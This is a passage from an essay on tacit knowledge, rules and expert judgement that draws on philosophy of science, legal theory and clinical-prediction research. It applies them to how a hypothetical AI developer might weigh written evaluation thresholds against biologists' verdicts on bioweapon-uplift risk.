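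Polanyi has another argument, which doesn't depend on the moment of performance. Teachers pass on skills partly in words, but they can define those words only by pointing, in the end, at examples, and the pupil has to work out what the examples have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. Apprentices can even pick up rules that the master does not explicitly know, according to a passage of *Personal Knowledge* in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*. The argument is a good reason to expect that no manual will replace training, but a weaker reason to think that expert judgement is special, because it applies to any definition, including that of a triangle.

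### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In the 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser that already worked in American laboratories. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed had learned something essential from personal contact with people who had already built one. Some builders, for example, got the length of a wire at the top of the device right by copying an existing laser, without knowing that the length mattered.

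Collins later decided that he and Polanyi had been using one term, tacit knowledge, for three different things. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for incidental reasons, such as the expert keeping a secret or not realising what the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on human bodies and brains. Collective tacit knowledge, such as what is acceptable to say in a conversation, belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living among people who have it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He gives the example of a master baker. Engineers can build machines to do much of the baker's work, but not to judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

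The three kinds feel the same to someone who lacks the knowledge, and they usually occur together, so an expert who says "I just know" could be relying on any of them. Larkfield's biologists probably have all three. A patient interviewer could list the remedies for a dying culture that are missing from the manuals, perhaps only because nobody has asked about them. How the biologists recognise a sick culture by eye is harder to put into words, but somebody might manage it by studying many cultures. Their sense of how much help is "meaningful" is most like the baker's sense of an acceptable loaf, because it depends on what other people would think matters.

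Thornton objects that Collins has switched from discussing knowledge to discussing tasks. Collins counts cycling as less tacit if a robot can ride by formula, but the robot doesn't change what a human cyclist knows. It also makes no sense to credit the laser builders with tacit knowledge of the wire if none of them knew anything about it. These are good objections to a theory of knowledge, but they matter much less to someone writing a safety standard, who only has to match the biologists' verdicts.

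### Criteria that scientists share and weigh differently

Kuhn's argument applies even to experts who can state their reasons clearly. He wrote that no proof can settle a choice between rival theories, and critics accused him of reducing the choice to mob psychology. Kuhn replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that scientists do share criteria, and he listed five. A good theory is accurate, is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, has broad scope, is simple, and leads to new findings.

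He saw two difficulties in using them. First, each criterion is imprecise. Copernicus's system was no simpler than Ptolemy's for calculating a planet's position, but it was simpler for explaining the rough pattern of the planets' movements, because it needed only one circle for each planet instead of two. Second, the criteria can conflict. Copernicus's system was simpler for explaining the rough pattern, but Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth to explain why stones fall and how pumps work. Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favour different theories on different questions. The oxygen theory accounted better for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory accounted better for why metals resemble one another more than their ores do.

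A small invented example shows what follows. Suppose that scientists give theory T 8 marks out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity, and give theory U 5 and 9. If a scientist puts a weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on simplicity, the totals are

T: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

U: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w.

T wins if w, the weight on accuracy, is more than 0.625. A scientist who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 prefers T, by 6.8 to 6.2, and a colleague who weighs accuracy and simplicity equally prefers U, by 7 to 6. They agree on the criteria and on every mark, and neither has made a mistake. However, a theory with 4 for accuracy and 3 for simplicity would lose to both T and U whatever the weights. The shared criteria therefore rule out some choices without settling the rest, which is why Kuhn came to call them values rather than rules.

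A committee could write the weights down. If it set w at 0.6, U would score higher. Kuhn's historical cases don't rule this out, but they show that scientists had not agreed on any weights, so the committee would be overruling some competent people who had violated none of the shared criteria. When two such people reach opposite verdicts, no rule can match both of them, and neither can a third expert. Better wording would not resolve their disagreement.

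John Norton, a philosopher of science, raises a different objection in seminar notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011). He argues that people choose their values, so Kuhn has left out the connection between the criteria and the truth. The members of a crazy cult may also have stable values, apply them with difficulty and argue about them at length. Norton thinks the connection is easy to make for some criteria, since an inconsistent theory can't be true, and much harder for simplicity. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, does treat the norms of method as reliable means of reaching the truth, but still finds that scientists need judgement to decide which norms are relevant and how much each counts. Norton's objection therefore weakens Kuhn's account of why the criteria are good ones, but doesn't affect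 Kuhn's point about weighing them.

### Rules for applying rules

Larkfield cannot completely get rid of judgement by writing more rules for applying the ones it has, for reasons Immanuel Kant explained in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781).

Suppose a new engineer asks what it means for a filter to be "robust", and the company adds a rule that attackers must succeed in fewer than one attempt in 500. She then asks whether rewording a failed question counts as a new attempt, and whether a partly useful answer counts as a success. The company can answer with more rules, but she has to know how to apply those too. If every rule needed another rule to explain how to apply it, she could never apply any of them. People do manage to apply rules, so at some point they must do it without a further rule to tell them how. Kant called this ability judgement, and thought that people could improve it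 by practice but could not learn it as a set of instructions.

Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a pupil who is told to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, sincerely believing that he is going on in the same way. In Collins's variant, the pupil writes a 2 at the end of the previous number each time, and so continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 82, 822, 8222. The teacher can explain further, but an unusual enough pupil can misunderstand that explanation too.

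Some judgement is therefore always necessary, even in arithmetic, but rules still constrain the answer. The pupil who writes 1,004 has made a mistake, which would be impossible if the instruction permitted every answer. Wittgenstein points out that a doubt may be possible in some circumstances without anybody having it or being able to have it. Collins concludes from the regress that words always leave a gap that tacit knowledge has to fill. Thornton thinks this overlooks Wittgenstein's remark that any explanation Wittgenstein can give himself he can also give to someone else. On this view, the teacher has no fuller, private version of the rule that the words failed to convey. Teacher and pupil both rely on training in a common practice, and the training for counting is so effective that people hardly ever disagree.

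In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart responds to lawyers who had drawn the sceptical conclusion. He describes someone who has promised to visit a friend but stays away to look after someone dangerously ill. Most people would accept the excuse, and nobody would infer that there is no rule about keeping promises. Hart says that a rule ending in "unless …" is still a rule. He also warns against assuming that a person who decides by intuition is not following a rule. A chess player may move a piece without thinking about the rules but would cite them if anyone objected, whereas a baby who pushes the piece to the same square is not playing chess. By the same test, experts who reach quick verdicts may sometimes be applying rules that they could state if pressed.

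The regress affects all rules equally, so it cannot explain why some are harder to apply than others. Any two clerks will agree that 114 correct answers are fewer than 120, but they may disagree about whether a filter is robust, even though both decisions require someone to apply words.

### Clear and doubtful cases of helping a novice

Hart explained the difference by what he called open texture, a term that Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* traces to a 1945 paper by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In a lecture published in 1958 and partly reprinted in Harvard University's *legal theory*, Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that every general word has a core of settled cases, without which people could not use it to communicate, surrounded by a "penumbra"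 of debatable ones.

Many safety frameworks contain something like the phrase "significantly helps a novice make a biological weapon". This phrase also has a core of clear cases. If novices with only the internet always fail, and novices with the model usually succeed because it guides them through every stage and corrects their mistakes, then the phrase covers that model on any reading. It does not cover a model that only gives a novice a school textbook's explanation of how infections spread.

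Suppose that the model provides only published information, but finds and organises in an afternoon what would take a novice a year of searching. The model has helped "significantly" if the word refers to how likely a real person is to gather the information before giving up, but not if it refers to what the novice could eventually do.

In another doubtful case, the model gets a novice through one difficult stage, but he lacks the skill for the others and never makes a weapon. Some readers will count this as helping to make a weapon because the model helped with part of the task, while others will not because the novice was never going to make one. The dying culture that worried Larkfield's biologists was roughly this kind of case.

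More knowledge of biology would not settle either case, because the uncertainty is about what the phrase was meant to prevent. Hart thought that people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are therefore partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet matters more than driving, but not whether it also matters more than a child's use of an electric toy car. Whoever rules on the toy car makes that choice, which makes the rule's meaning more definite for future cases.

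Larkfield could make the choice in advance by defining significant help as information that is not publicly available. The afternoon's search would then clearly not count, but neither would help from a later model that saved ten years of searching, or that explained published papers so well that novices could suddenly use them. Hart wrote that people who freeze the meaning of a term in this way settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". He thought that people can anticipate cases better in some fields than in others, and he did not conclude that all rules are bad. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances would change anyone's mind about it, but in frontier AI future cases are hard to anticipate.

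*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, insisted that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself, even in the core cases. His counterexample was a working army truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the reasons for the ban hardly apply to it. The phrase about novices has a similar exception. A model that could guide a beginner through every stage might be kept on an isolated machine that only a few government scientists can use. The phrase covers the model, although no novice will ever have access to it. Fuller's example shows that people sometimes need to consider a rule's purpose even where its words are clear, but it does not justify a committee in deciding that a truck making deliveries is not a vehicle.

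### Three claims about experts

Polanyi's examples are good evidence that experts cannot state all their reasons, at least while they are working. This does not show that their verdicts are right, or that no rule can match them.

The people who anticipated the shocks could not say how they did it, but a list of syllables would have matched their predictions. Statistical models can likewise match experts without using the reasons that the experts give. Conversely, an official who secretly decided cases by tossing a coin could fully explain his decisions in one sentence, but no rule about the facts of the cases would reproduce his verdicts. The failure of a rule to match someone's judgements is therefore not a sign that the person has deep insight.

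A verdict whose grounds are hard to state can still be wrong. Polanyi mentions an experiment in which Smith and Henrickson showed people a smiling face too briefly for them to identify it, then showed them unsmiling faces for long enough to see properly. People saw the unsmiling faces as smiling slightly, because they were relying on something that misled them and that they could not report.

Larkfield's biologists could not say which written question would have caught what they saw. This suggests only that they cannot state all their reasons. To find out whether a rule could match their verdicts, the company would have to write one and compare its results with theirs on models that the rule's writers had not seen. Even a perfect match would not show that the biologists were right, because that depends on what novices could do with the models.

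## Which experts count, and when rules should overrule them

Larkfield has to choose its experts before it can check a rule against their verdicts. Two other biologists might have considered the dying culture unimportant. Lakatos faced the same choice when he tested rules of scientific method against the verdicts of leading scientists, but he said very little about how to pick them.

### A circle in the choice of experts

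Laudan (1986), in *Some Problems Facing Intuitionist Meta-Methodologies*, saw a possible circularity here, which Sankey spells out in *Lakatosian Particularism*. To test a rule of method, a philosopher needs the verdicts of good scientists. He must first identify the scientists, and the natural way to do that is by their use of scientific methods. But he can't tell which methods are scientific until he has finished the test. Sankey thinks the problem arises before anyone ranks scientists as leading or ordinary, because the philosopher cannot yet tell scientists from other people.

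Suppose Larkfield could ask twenty biologists whether written questions reveal dangerous help. Twelve think they do, and eight think only lab work would, so 60% agree. The company then decides that a qualified evaluator is someone who uses written tests. This excludes the eight and leaves the other twelve unanimous, although nobody has learned anything about written tests. Nola and Sankey, in *A Selective Survey of Theories of Scientific Method*, suggest that Lakatos might need agreement of, say, 80% before using a verdict to decide an important question of method. Larkfield's panel now passes that threshold only because it lost members. Lakatos had noticed that Popper's rules, which require a unanimous scientific jury, allow the same trick, because the jury can always become unanimous by expelling the minority as cranks.

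Nola and Sankey raise further practical difficulties. Somebody would have to survey the scientists, who might be evenly divided or might later change their minds. Scientists' verdicts are worth little outside the sciences they know. The scientists also must not rely on a theory of method when they give their verdicts, or the argument becomes circular again.

The people Lakatos called elitists faced the same problem, and according to Forrai they used sociological and psychological criteria to identify the elite. Larkfield could likewise judge expertise by years of laboratory work or published papers, without first deciding which test is right. This would make the choice of experts less circular, but some circularity would remain, because senior scientists award posts and accept papers partly based on whether the work uses approved methods. A record of practical success is a better criterion,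 because nobody needs a theory of testing to recognise a biologist's skill if her cultures survive more often than her colleagues' do. But her skill with cultures may not make her any better than others at predicting what a novice will do with a model.

### Starting from cases or from criteria

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm discussed a similar circle in a 1973 lecture. He asked what we know, and how we decide whether we know something. We could work out a criterion of knowledge by inspecting a list of things we know, and we could draw up that list by applying a criterion, so each task seems to require that we have finished the other. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and Sankey traces it to the sceptics of ancient Greece.

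Chisholm saw three ways to respond. A sceptic concludes that we cannot do either task. A "methodist" adopts a criterion first and counts as knowledge whatever satisfies it. A "particularist" starts from clear cases, such as the philosopher G. E. Moore's knowledge that he had two hands, and looks for a criterion that fits them. At Larkfield, a methodist would adopt the 60% line and accept its results for every model. A particularist would start with models that everyone already considers dangerous or harmless, and move the line until it sorted them correctly.

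Chisholm chose particularism because the methodist's criterion seemed arbitrary to him, since no known cases constrained the choice. He admitted that the particularist assumes what the sceptic denies, and wrote that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question".

Lakatos was a particularist about scientific method, but Sankey argues that he can't use Chisholm's defence. Chisholm can reasonably beg the question because he starts from common sense, and hardly anyone seriously doubts that Moore knew he had hands. Lakatos wanted to use scientists' verdicts to settle a dispute among rival theories of method, none of which is the common-sense view. Supporters of these theories may not even agree on which cases to use. An inductivist will point to a theory that observations confirmed, a follower of Popper to a dramatic refutation, and a conventionalist to a very simple theory. If Lakatos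 assumes that his own scientists are the right ones, their verdicts are no longer neutral.

Sankey concludes that the circularity damages Lakatos's approach beyond repair. This seems right for disputed cases, but Lakatos's argument against Popper still holds. Popper and the inductivists both counted Newton's theory among the great achievements, so it made no difference whose verdict Lakatos used. A company can check its experts in the same way, by choosing panels using several defensible methods. If every panel reaches the same verdict, the company doesn't need to know which method was right. If the verdict changes with the panel, whoever chose the panel has in effect decided the case.

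### Letting rules and verdicts correct each other

Another option is to give neither the rules nor the cases priority. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed this for logic, in a procedure now called reflective equilibrium. We change a rule if it permits an inference we cannot accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. We keep adjusting both until the rules and the inferences agree, and Goodman held that this agreement justifies both. Philosophers later applied the procedure to induction and, most famously, to ethics.

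Larkfield could use the procedure to reconcile its test score with its biologists' judgement. The company could lower the alert line to 55%, or add questions about dying cultures and test the model again. Or it could show the biologists that the remedy they thought people learned only at the bench is in a common manual, which might change their minds. The procedure is attractive because both the text and the experts can be corrected. Lakatos had something similar in mind when he gave scientists time to reconsider a verdict that clashed with a rule.

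Nola and Sankey doubt that reflective equilibrium can decide between theories of scientific method. Agreement between rules and verdicts does not justify either, since someone could collect invalid arguments, write rules that permit them all, and have a consistent system. The result also depends on how much weight people give their verdicts relative to their rules. And the procedure produces only one equilibrium at a time, so two companies could each bring their tests and experts into agreement but end up with different thresholds. They would need a further standard to decide which equilibrium was better, and the choice would then depend mostly on that standard.

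The procedure still seems sensible for revising a test plan between models. It is much less useful to a committee that has to decide this week, because it allows either side to be changed, and managers who want to release the model will be tempted to change whichever side is blocking it.

### Testing rules by their results

By 1986 Laudan had given up his plan to test rules against a fixed list of approved cases. *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* (Sankey 2020) gives Laudan's reasons. The plan put the listed verdicts beyond correction and relied on people sharing them. People do not all share them, and even when they do, several rival rules may fit the cases equally well. The philosopher Janet Kourany had already pointed out that educated people's verdicts may simply reflect their science education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry that, by Lakatos's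 test, the best philosophy of science might simply approve of whatever scientists do.

In 1987 Laudan proposed that philosophers should treat a rule of method as advice about means: "if your goal is y, you ought to do x". Whether doing x leads to y is a question of fact, and the history of science contains evidence about it, so philosophers can assess the rule without first identifying an élite of experts. His approach also separates the quality of a method from the good sense of the people who used it. Evaluators may have acted reasonably, given what they knew, in using a test that later turned out to be poor.

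One such claim in Larkfield's test plan is that written questions are a good way to find out whether a model helps novices. The company could check this by having novices use several models on harmless laboratory tasks and seeing whether the models that scored highest on the written questions also helped the most. Such a study would be better evidence about the test than any number of verdicts. The company would still need verdicts, because someone has to judge whether the harmless tasks resemble the dangerous ones, and no study can determine how much help should count as "meaningful".

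### Lakatos's divided authority

In his paper on the history of science, Lakatos described Popper as wanting a fixed statute law to separate good science from bad. Polanyi and the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought there could be only case law. Lakatos found a great deal of truth in their view, because every general law philosophers had proposed so far conflicted with the verdicts of the best scientists. He thought it would be hubris to demand that physics start again because Newton or Einstein had broken a philosopher's rules.

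Lakatos still gave the written law a share of the authority. He thought scientists must keep a large say because philosophers have not put all of the scientists' wisdom into written law and never could. But a written law may occasionally be right where the scientists' judgement fails. Motterlini, in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, presents this "pluralistic system of authority" as a partial concession to Feyerabend's scepticism about laws that philosophers lay down in advance.

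Lakatos thought the weight given to written rules and to expert judgement should depend on the condition of the field. He argued that written rules should become much more important when a tradition degenerates or a bad new one is founded, because people can then use them to resist the authority of corrupt case law. He compared this to invoking the rules of grammar when ordinary language decays into journalese. In footnotes, he named modern particle physics as an apparent case of decay, and some of the main schools of sociology and psychology as bad new traditions. He added in another footnote that a good methodology, "distilled" from the mature sciences, may play an important role in immature and dubious disciplines. He thought theoretical physicists should be left to govern themselves, but not institutes for science planning or "computerized social astrology". His tone is satirical, and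 he gave no test for when a discipline is mature.

Lakatos had seen an élite decline because of how officials chose its members. In a 1956 speech in Hungary, which Motterlini quotes, he described years of "counter-selection", in which officials promoted colourless, disciplined men over talented ones who showed initiative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had himself worked at the Ministry of Education in the late 1940s, listing university teachers for the communists to dismiss once they took over. When experts owe their positions to a process like this, even perfect agreement among them is mainly evidence of how officials chose them.

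Laudan objected that Lakatos's position on authority is hard to reconcile with his method of testing rules against scientists' verdicts. If the verdicts are the evidence for a rule, it is odd to use the rule to judge those scientists wrong. Sankey finds Lakatos's remarks too brief to show whether he had changed his mind.

The footnote on immature disciplines suggests a way to reconcile them. Philosophers could support a rule with the verdicts of physicists and then apply it to sociologists, so the rule would not be used against the experts whose verdicts support it. That removes the contradiction, but it assumes that a rule suited to physics will also suit sociology. Someone also has to judge whether a tradition is degenerating, and the obvious way for Lakatos to do so is by his own rules, which means the written rules would determine when they should overrule experts.

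One attempt to judge a field in this way went badly. In 1974 Lakatos's disciple Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, examined two research programmes on why groups of people differ in their average intelligence test scores. Urbach found that the programme that explained the differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one that explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flynn showed that children and grandchildren were scoring far higher than earlier generations. Heredity could not explain differences between such closely related groups, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's rules allow for reversals, but a university that had used them in 1974 to overrule the environmental researchers would have made a mistake.

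### How mature frontier AI evaluation is

Frontier AI evaluation has some claim to being a mature practice. Evaluators share a set of methods, some bring skills from much older fields such as microbiology, and nearly everyone would agree about extreme cases.

Few release decisions are about extreme cases, however, and evaluators have only a few years of past verdicts, whereas Lakatos had two centuries' worth. Feyerabend denied that scientists share a common wisdom about particular achievements, even with so long a record, because (in Motterlini's summary) revolutions change the criteria along with the theories. Frontier AI evaluators also rarely find out whether a verdict was right, since a model that caused no disaster may have been safe, or may never have been used by anyone who both wanted to misuse it and knew how.

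The case for calling the field immature is stronger, because developers have not agreed on what to compare a model's help with. According to Lakatos's footnote, written rules should count for more in an immature field. But he meant rules drawn from mature sciences. The nearest equivalents for AI are the limits used in aviation and nuclear power, which apply to failures and deaths rather than abilities. If evaluators write the rules themselves, the rules will depend on the same people and the same thin evidence as the verdicts they are supposed to correct.

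A fixed rule has one advantage in a young field. When everyone applies the same test, its mistakes form a pattern, so they are much easier to find and correct than the mistakes in a hundred separate judgements. The field is also more mature in some areas than in others. Larkfield's biologists have years of experience with sick cultures but very little with how novices use AI models, and their verdict of "meaningful help" depends on both.

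Finally, commercial interest may distort the practice. A developer may choose the tests, interpret its own standard, and control the money or access that evaluators depend on. This can affect the findings even if nobody lies. If a company rehires only evaluators who find few problems, its panel will eventually consist of people who sincerely find few problems, much as Hungarian officials ended up with disciplined scholars.

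But an interest in the outcome does not show that a particular verdict is wrong. The companies that could not rule out that their models had reached a threshold in 2025 added safeguards as a precaution, although it would presumably have been cheaper not to. Caution can also be good for a company's reputation, so this is weak evidence in either direction. Written rules are not free of interest either, since the people who chose the 60% line work for Larkfield. A rule protects against interest only if outsiders wrote it, or if its writers set it before they knew the results and did not change it afterwards.

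Of the three descriptions, "immature" fits best, because evaluators lack a body of verdicts that later events have confirmed. Evaluators' interests may distort their judgement, and this has to be checked case by case.

### Agreement and independence

Whether the experts' verdict should override a rule depends a good deal on whether they agree and are independent. Independent experts do not rely on the developer for money or access, did not learn their verdict from the rule, and do not simply follow one another.

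Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. Suppose two experts each misjudge one in five dangerous models and one in five harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, they are wrong in 4 cases out of 68, or about 6% of the time. If one always copies the other, they always agree and are wrong 20% of the time.

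The table below is this reference's own inference from these arguments. Neither Lakatos nor his critics proposed it.

| | Experts are independent | Experts are not independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree** | The verdict should normally prevail, and the company should revise the rule for later models. | The rule should set a minimum. The verdict can add safeguards, but can remove them only if independent experts confirm it. |
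| **Experts disagree** | The rule should settle the present case, because otherwise the choice of expert would settle it. The company should find out why the experts disagree. | The rule should prevail if outsiders wrote it or its writers fixed it before the results. If not, independent experts should judge the case. |

Independent experts who agree should prevail only "normally", because they may share the same training and mistakes, or work in a field where nobody gets the feedback that makes intuition reliable. The table treats warnings and reassurances from dependent experts differently because a developer usually gains from a release, which puts pressure on the experts who depend on it to call the model harmless. An expert who warns against the model is resisting that pressure, whereas one who reassures may be giving in to it. The argument is weaker for evaluators who gain from raising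 alarm, for instance because a frightening report brings them more work.

Larkfield's two biologists agree, but the company is paying them, so they belong in the upper right of the table. The committee rightly decided that their warning was enough to justify adding safeguards to a model that had scored below the alert line. If the model had scored 61% and the same two people had called it harmless, their word would not have been enough to justify removing the safeguards. Larkfield would have needed biologists with no stake in the release, working separately and without knowing the score. If they too had found the model harmless, the company could reasonably have departed from its rule, as long as it recorded the departure openly and set a new alert line before testing the next model.

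## Experiments comparing formulas with experts

Larkfield could write a rule for judging models and compare its results with the biologists' verdicts. Psychologists have run similar comparisons since the middle of the twentieth century, usually with clinicians, admissions committees or bankers. Their experiments help to show whether a formula reproduces an expert's verdicts and, separately, whether it predicts outcomes better than the expert does. A formula may reproduce the verdicts poorly and still predict outcomes better, because the expert may be wrong in the cases where they disagree.

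### Formulas and clinicians predicting the same outcomes

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study, as the psychologists Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Meehl attributed the clinicians' lower accuracy partly to systematic mistakes, such as ignoring how common an outcome is. If only 5 in 100 patients become violent, a clinician who predicts violence for 30 of them must be wrong at least 25 times.

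*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half they had no substantial advantage. This is a good reason to use a formula by default where one exists, especially as formulas are cheaper, but it doesn't show that experts are useless.

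In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout state as a general rule that, for predictions about people and society, a formula is at least as reliable as an expert using the same evidence, and usually more so. They also mention a formula that accounted for 83% of the variation in the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines and did better than expert tasters.

The judgement of Larkfield's biologists and its test score were based on different evidence, so the rule would apply only if someone recorded what the biologists noticed in a form that a formula could use.

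### Formulas that imitate a particular clinician

Researchers can also build a formula from an expert's judgements instead of from outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, did this with ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The patients already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings.

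For each psychologist, he calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses at this stage. He ended up with 29 formulas, each imitating one psychologist.

The formulas imitated the clinicians fairly well. The correlation between a typical clinician's ratings and those of the matching formula was about 0.77, where 0 would mean that the two sets of ratings had no linear relationship and 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. The formula therefore accounted for 0.77², or about 59%, of the variation in the clinician's ratings. Some of the rest was probably inconsistency that would not have recurred if the clinicians had rated the same profiles again. Goldberg reports that, in many earlier studies, formulas of this kind had predicted a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own repeated verdicts did.

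The formulas also predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians they imitated. The correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the typical clinician's ratings and 0.31 for the typical formula's. The formula was more accurate in 25 of the 29 pairs. Goldberg then set the weights using only a tenth of the patients and compared each clinician with the formula on the rest. The formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But neither the clinicians nor the formulas were very accurate, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the diagnoses.

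A formula that copies a clinician's judgements can be more accurate than the clinician because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is tired, bored or distracted may rate a profile differently from the way he rated it last week. These fluctuations can only make his ratings less accurate, and the formula removes them by applying the same weights every time. But it also leaves out anything useful he saw in combinations of scores that a weighted sum can't represent. The formula does better if his inconsistency reduces his accuracy more than those insights improve it.

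Goldberg used an equation to compare the two effects. In simplified notation,

formula's accuracy = G × E

clinician's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²).

E measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and S how well a weighted sum reproduces the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what each of them leaves unexplained, so it measures any insight that a weighted sum misses. The averages for the 29 clinicians were E = 0.46, S = 0.77, G = 0.68 and C = 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. Departing from his own weights costs the clinician about 0.07 of this, and his extra insight earns back only about 0.05, which leaves him with roughly 0.29. (The measured average was 0.28, because the other figures are rounded averages too.)

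Averaging several people's judgements also reduces inconsistency, and in Goldberg's data it worked better. The average rating of all 29 clinicians had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula that imitated the average rating and 0.31 for the typical formula. Goldberg thought it inefficient to have every clinician judge every case, which is a serious objection in a hospital with thousands of patients. It matters much less to an AI developer that releases only a few major models a year and could ask ten specialists about each one.

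Neither averaging nor imitation corrects a mistake that all the judges share. If all 29 clinicians had relied on a scale irrelevant to psychosis, the average and the formulas would have depended on it too.

### Crude weights and well-chosen factors

If formulas succeed because they capture an expert's wisdom, weights taken from experts should work better than weights chosen at random. Dawes tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), using data from five studies. He and a colleague, Corrigan, generated 10,000 formulas for each study. They put all the factors on a common scale and decided in advance whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but chose the size of every weight at random. They also tried giving every factor the same weight.

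Goldberg's study was one of the five. In two others, students at the universities of Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten facts about each. The fourth compared an admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the same students. In the fifth, people learned to estimate values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses according to their size, shape and greyness. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes. Its last column is for weights that researchers fitted to known outcomes and then tested on other cases.

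| What people predicted | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
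| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

In every study, a formula with equal weights did better than one built to imitate the judges, and formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitation or better in most studies. The judges' own weights therefore contributed little. The formulas succeeded because they consistently used relevant factors and counted them in the right direction. The individual figures are somewhat uncertain, because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later ones for only 23 of the 111 students.

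Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same factors tend to be strongly correlated. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated factors with the same spread. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y weight the factors quite differently, but their correlation is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.8. If X and Y tend to rise together, the correlation is even higher.

This is consistent with Kuhn's point that scientists who share criteria can disagree because they weigh them differently. Dawes was ranking many candidates, and any sensible weights would put most of them in much the same order. Kuhn was interested in choices between two strong theories with opposite virtues, where the weights decide the result. A release decision may be of either kind. A model that does badly on every safety test will fail under any weights, but a model with strong filters and weak security may pass or fail depending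 on which counts for more.

Dawes still thought experts were essential, because somebody has to know which factors to look at. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a lymphatic cancer, recorded various features of each biopsy, and then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did predict survival. Larkfield might likewise learn more if its biologists recorded specific things, such as whether the model corrected a novice's mistake without being asked, before they gave an overall verdict.

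Dawes knew of only one published exception to the success of formulas that imitate judges, a study by Libby. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were correct for 74% of the firms, and the formulas imitating them were correct for 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some ratios that had skewed distributions and found that 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, gave the correct answer for 80% of the firms. A formula's performance can therefore depend on how its writers prepare the numbers, which also takes some expertise.

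### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, with 90% confidence, that a man will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula's writers to have included them, but one would obviously keep him at home.

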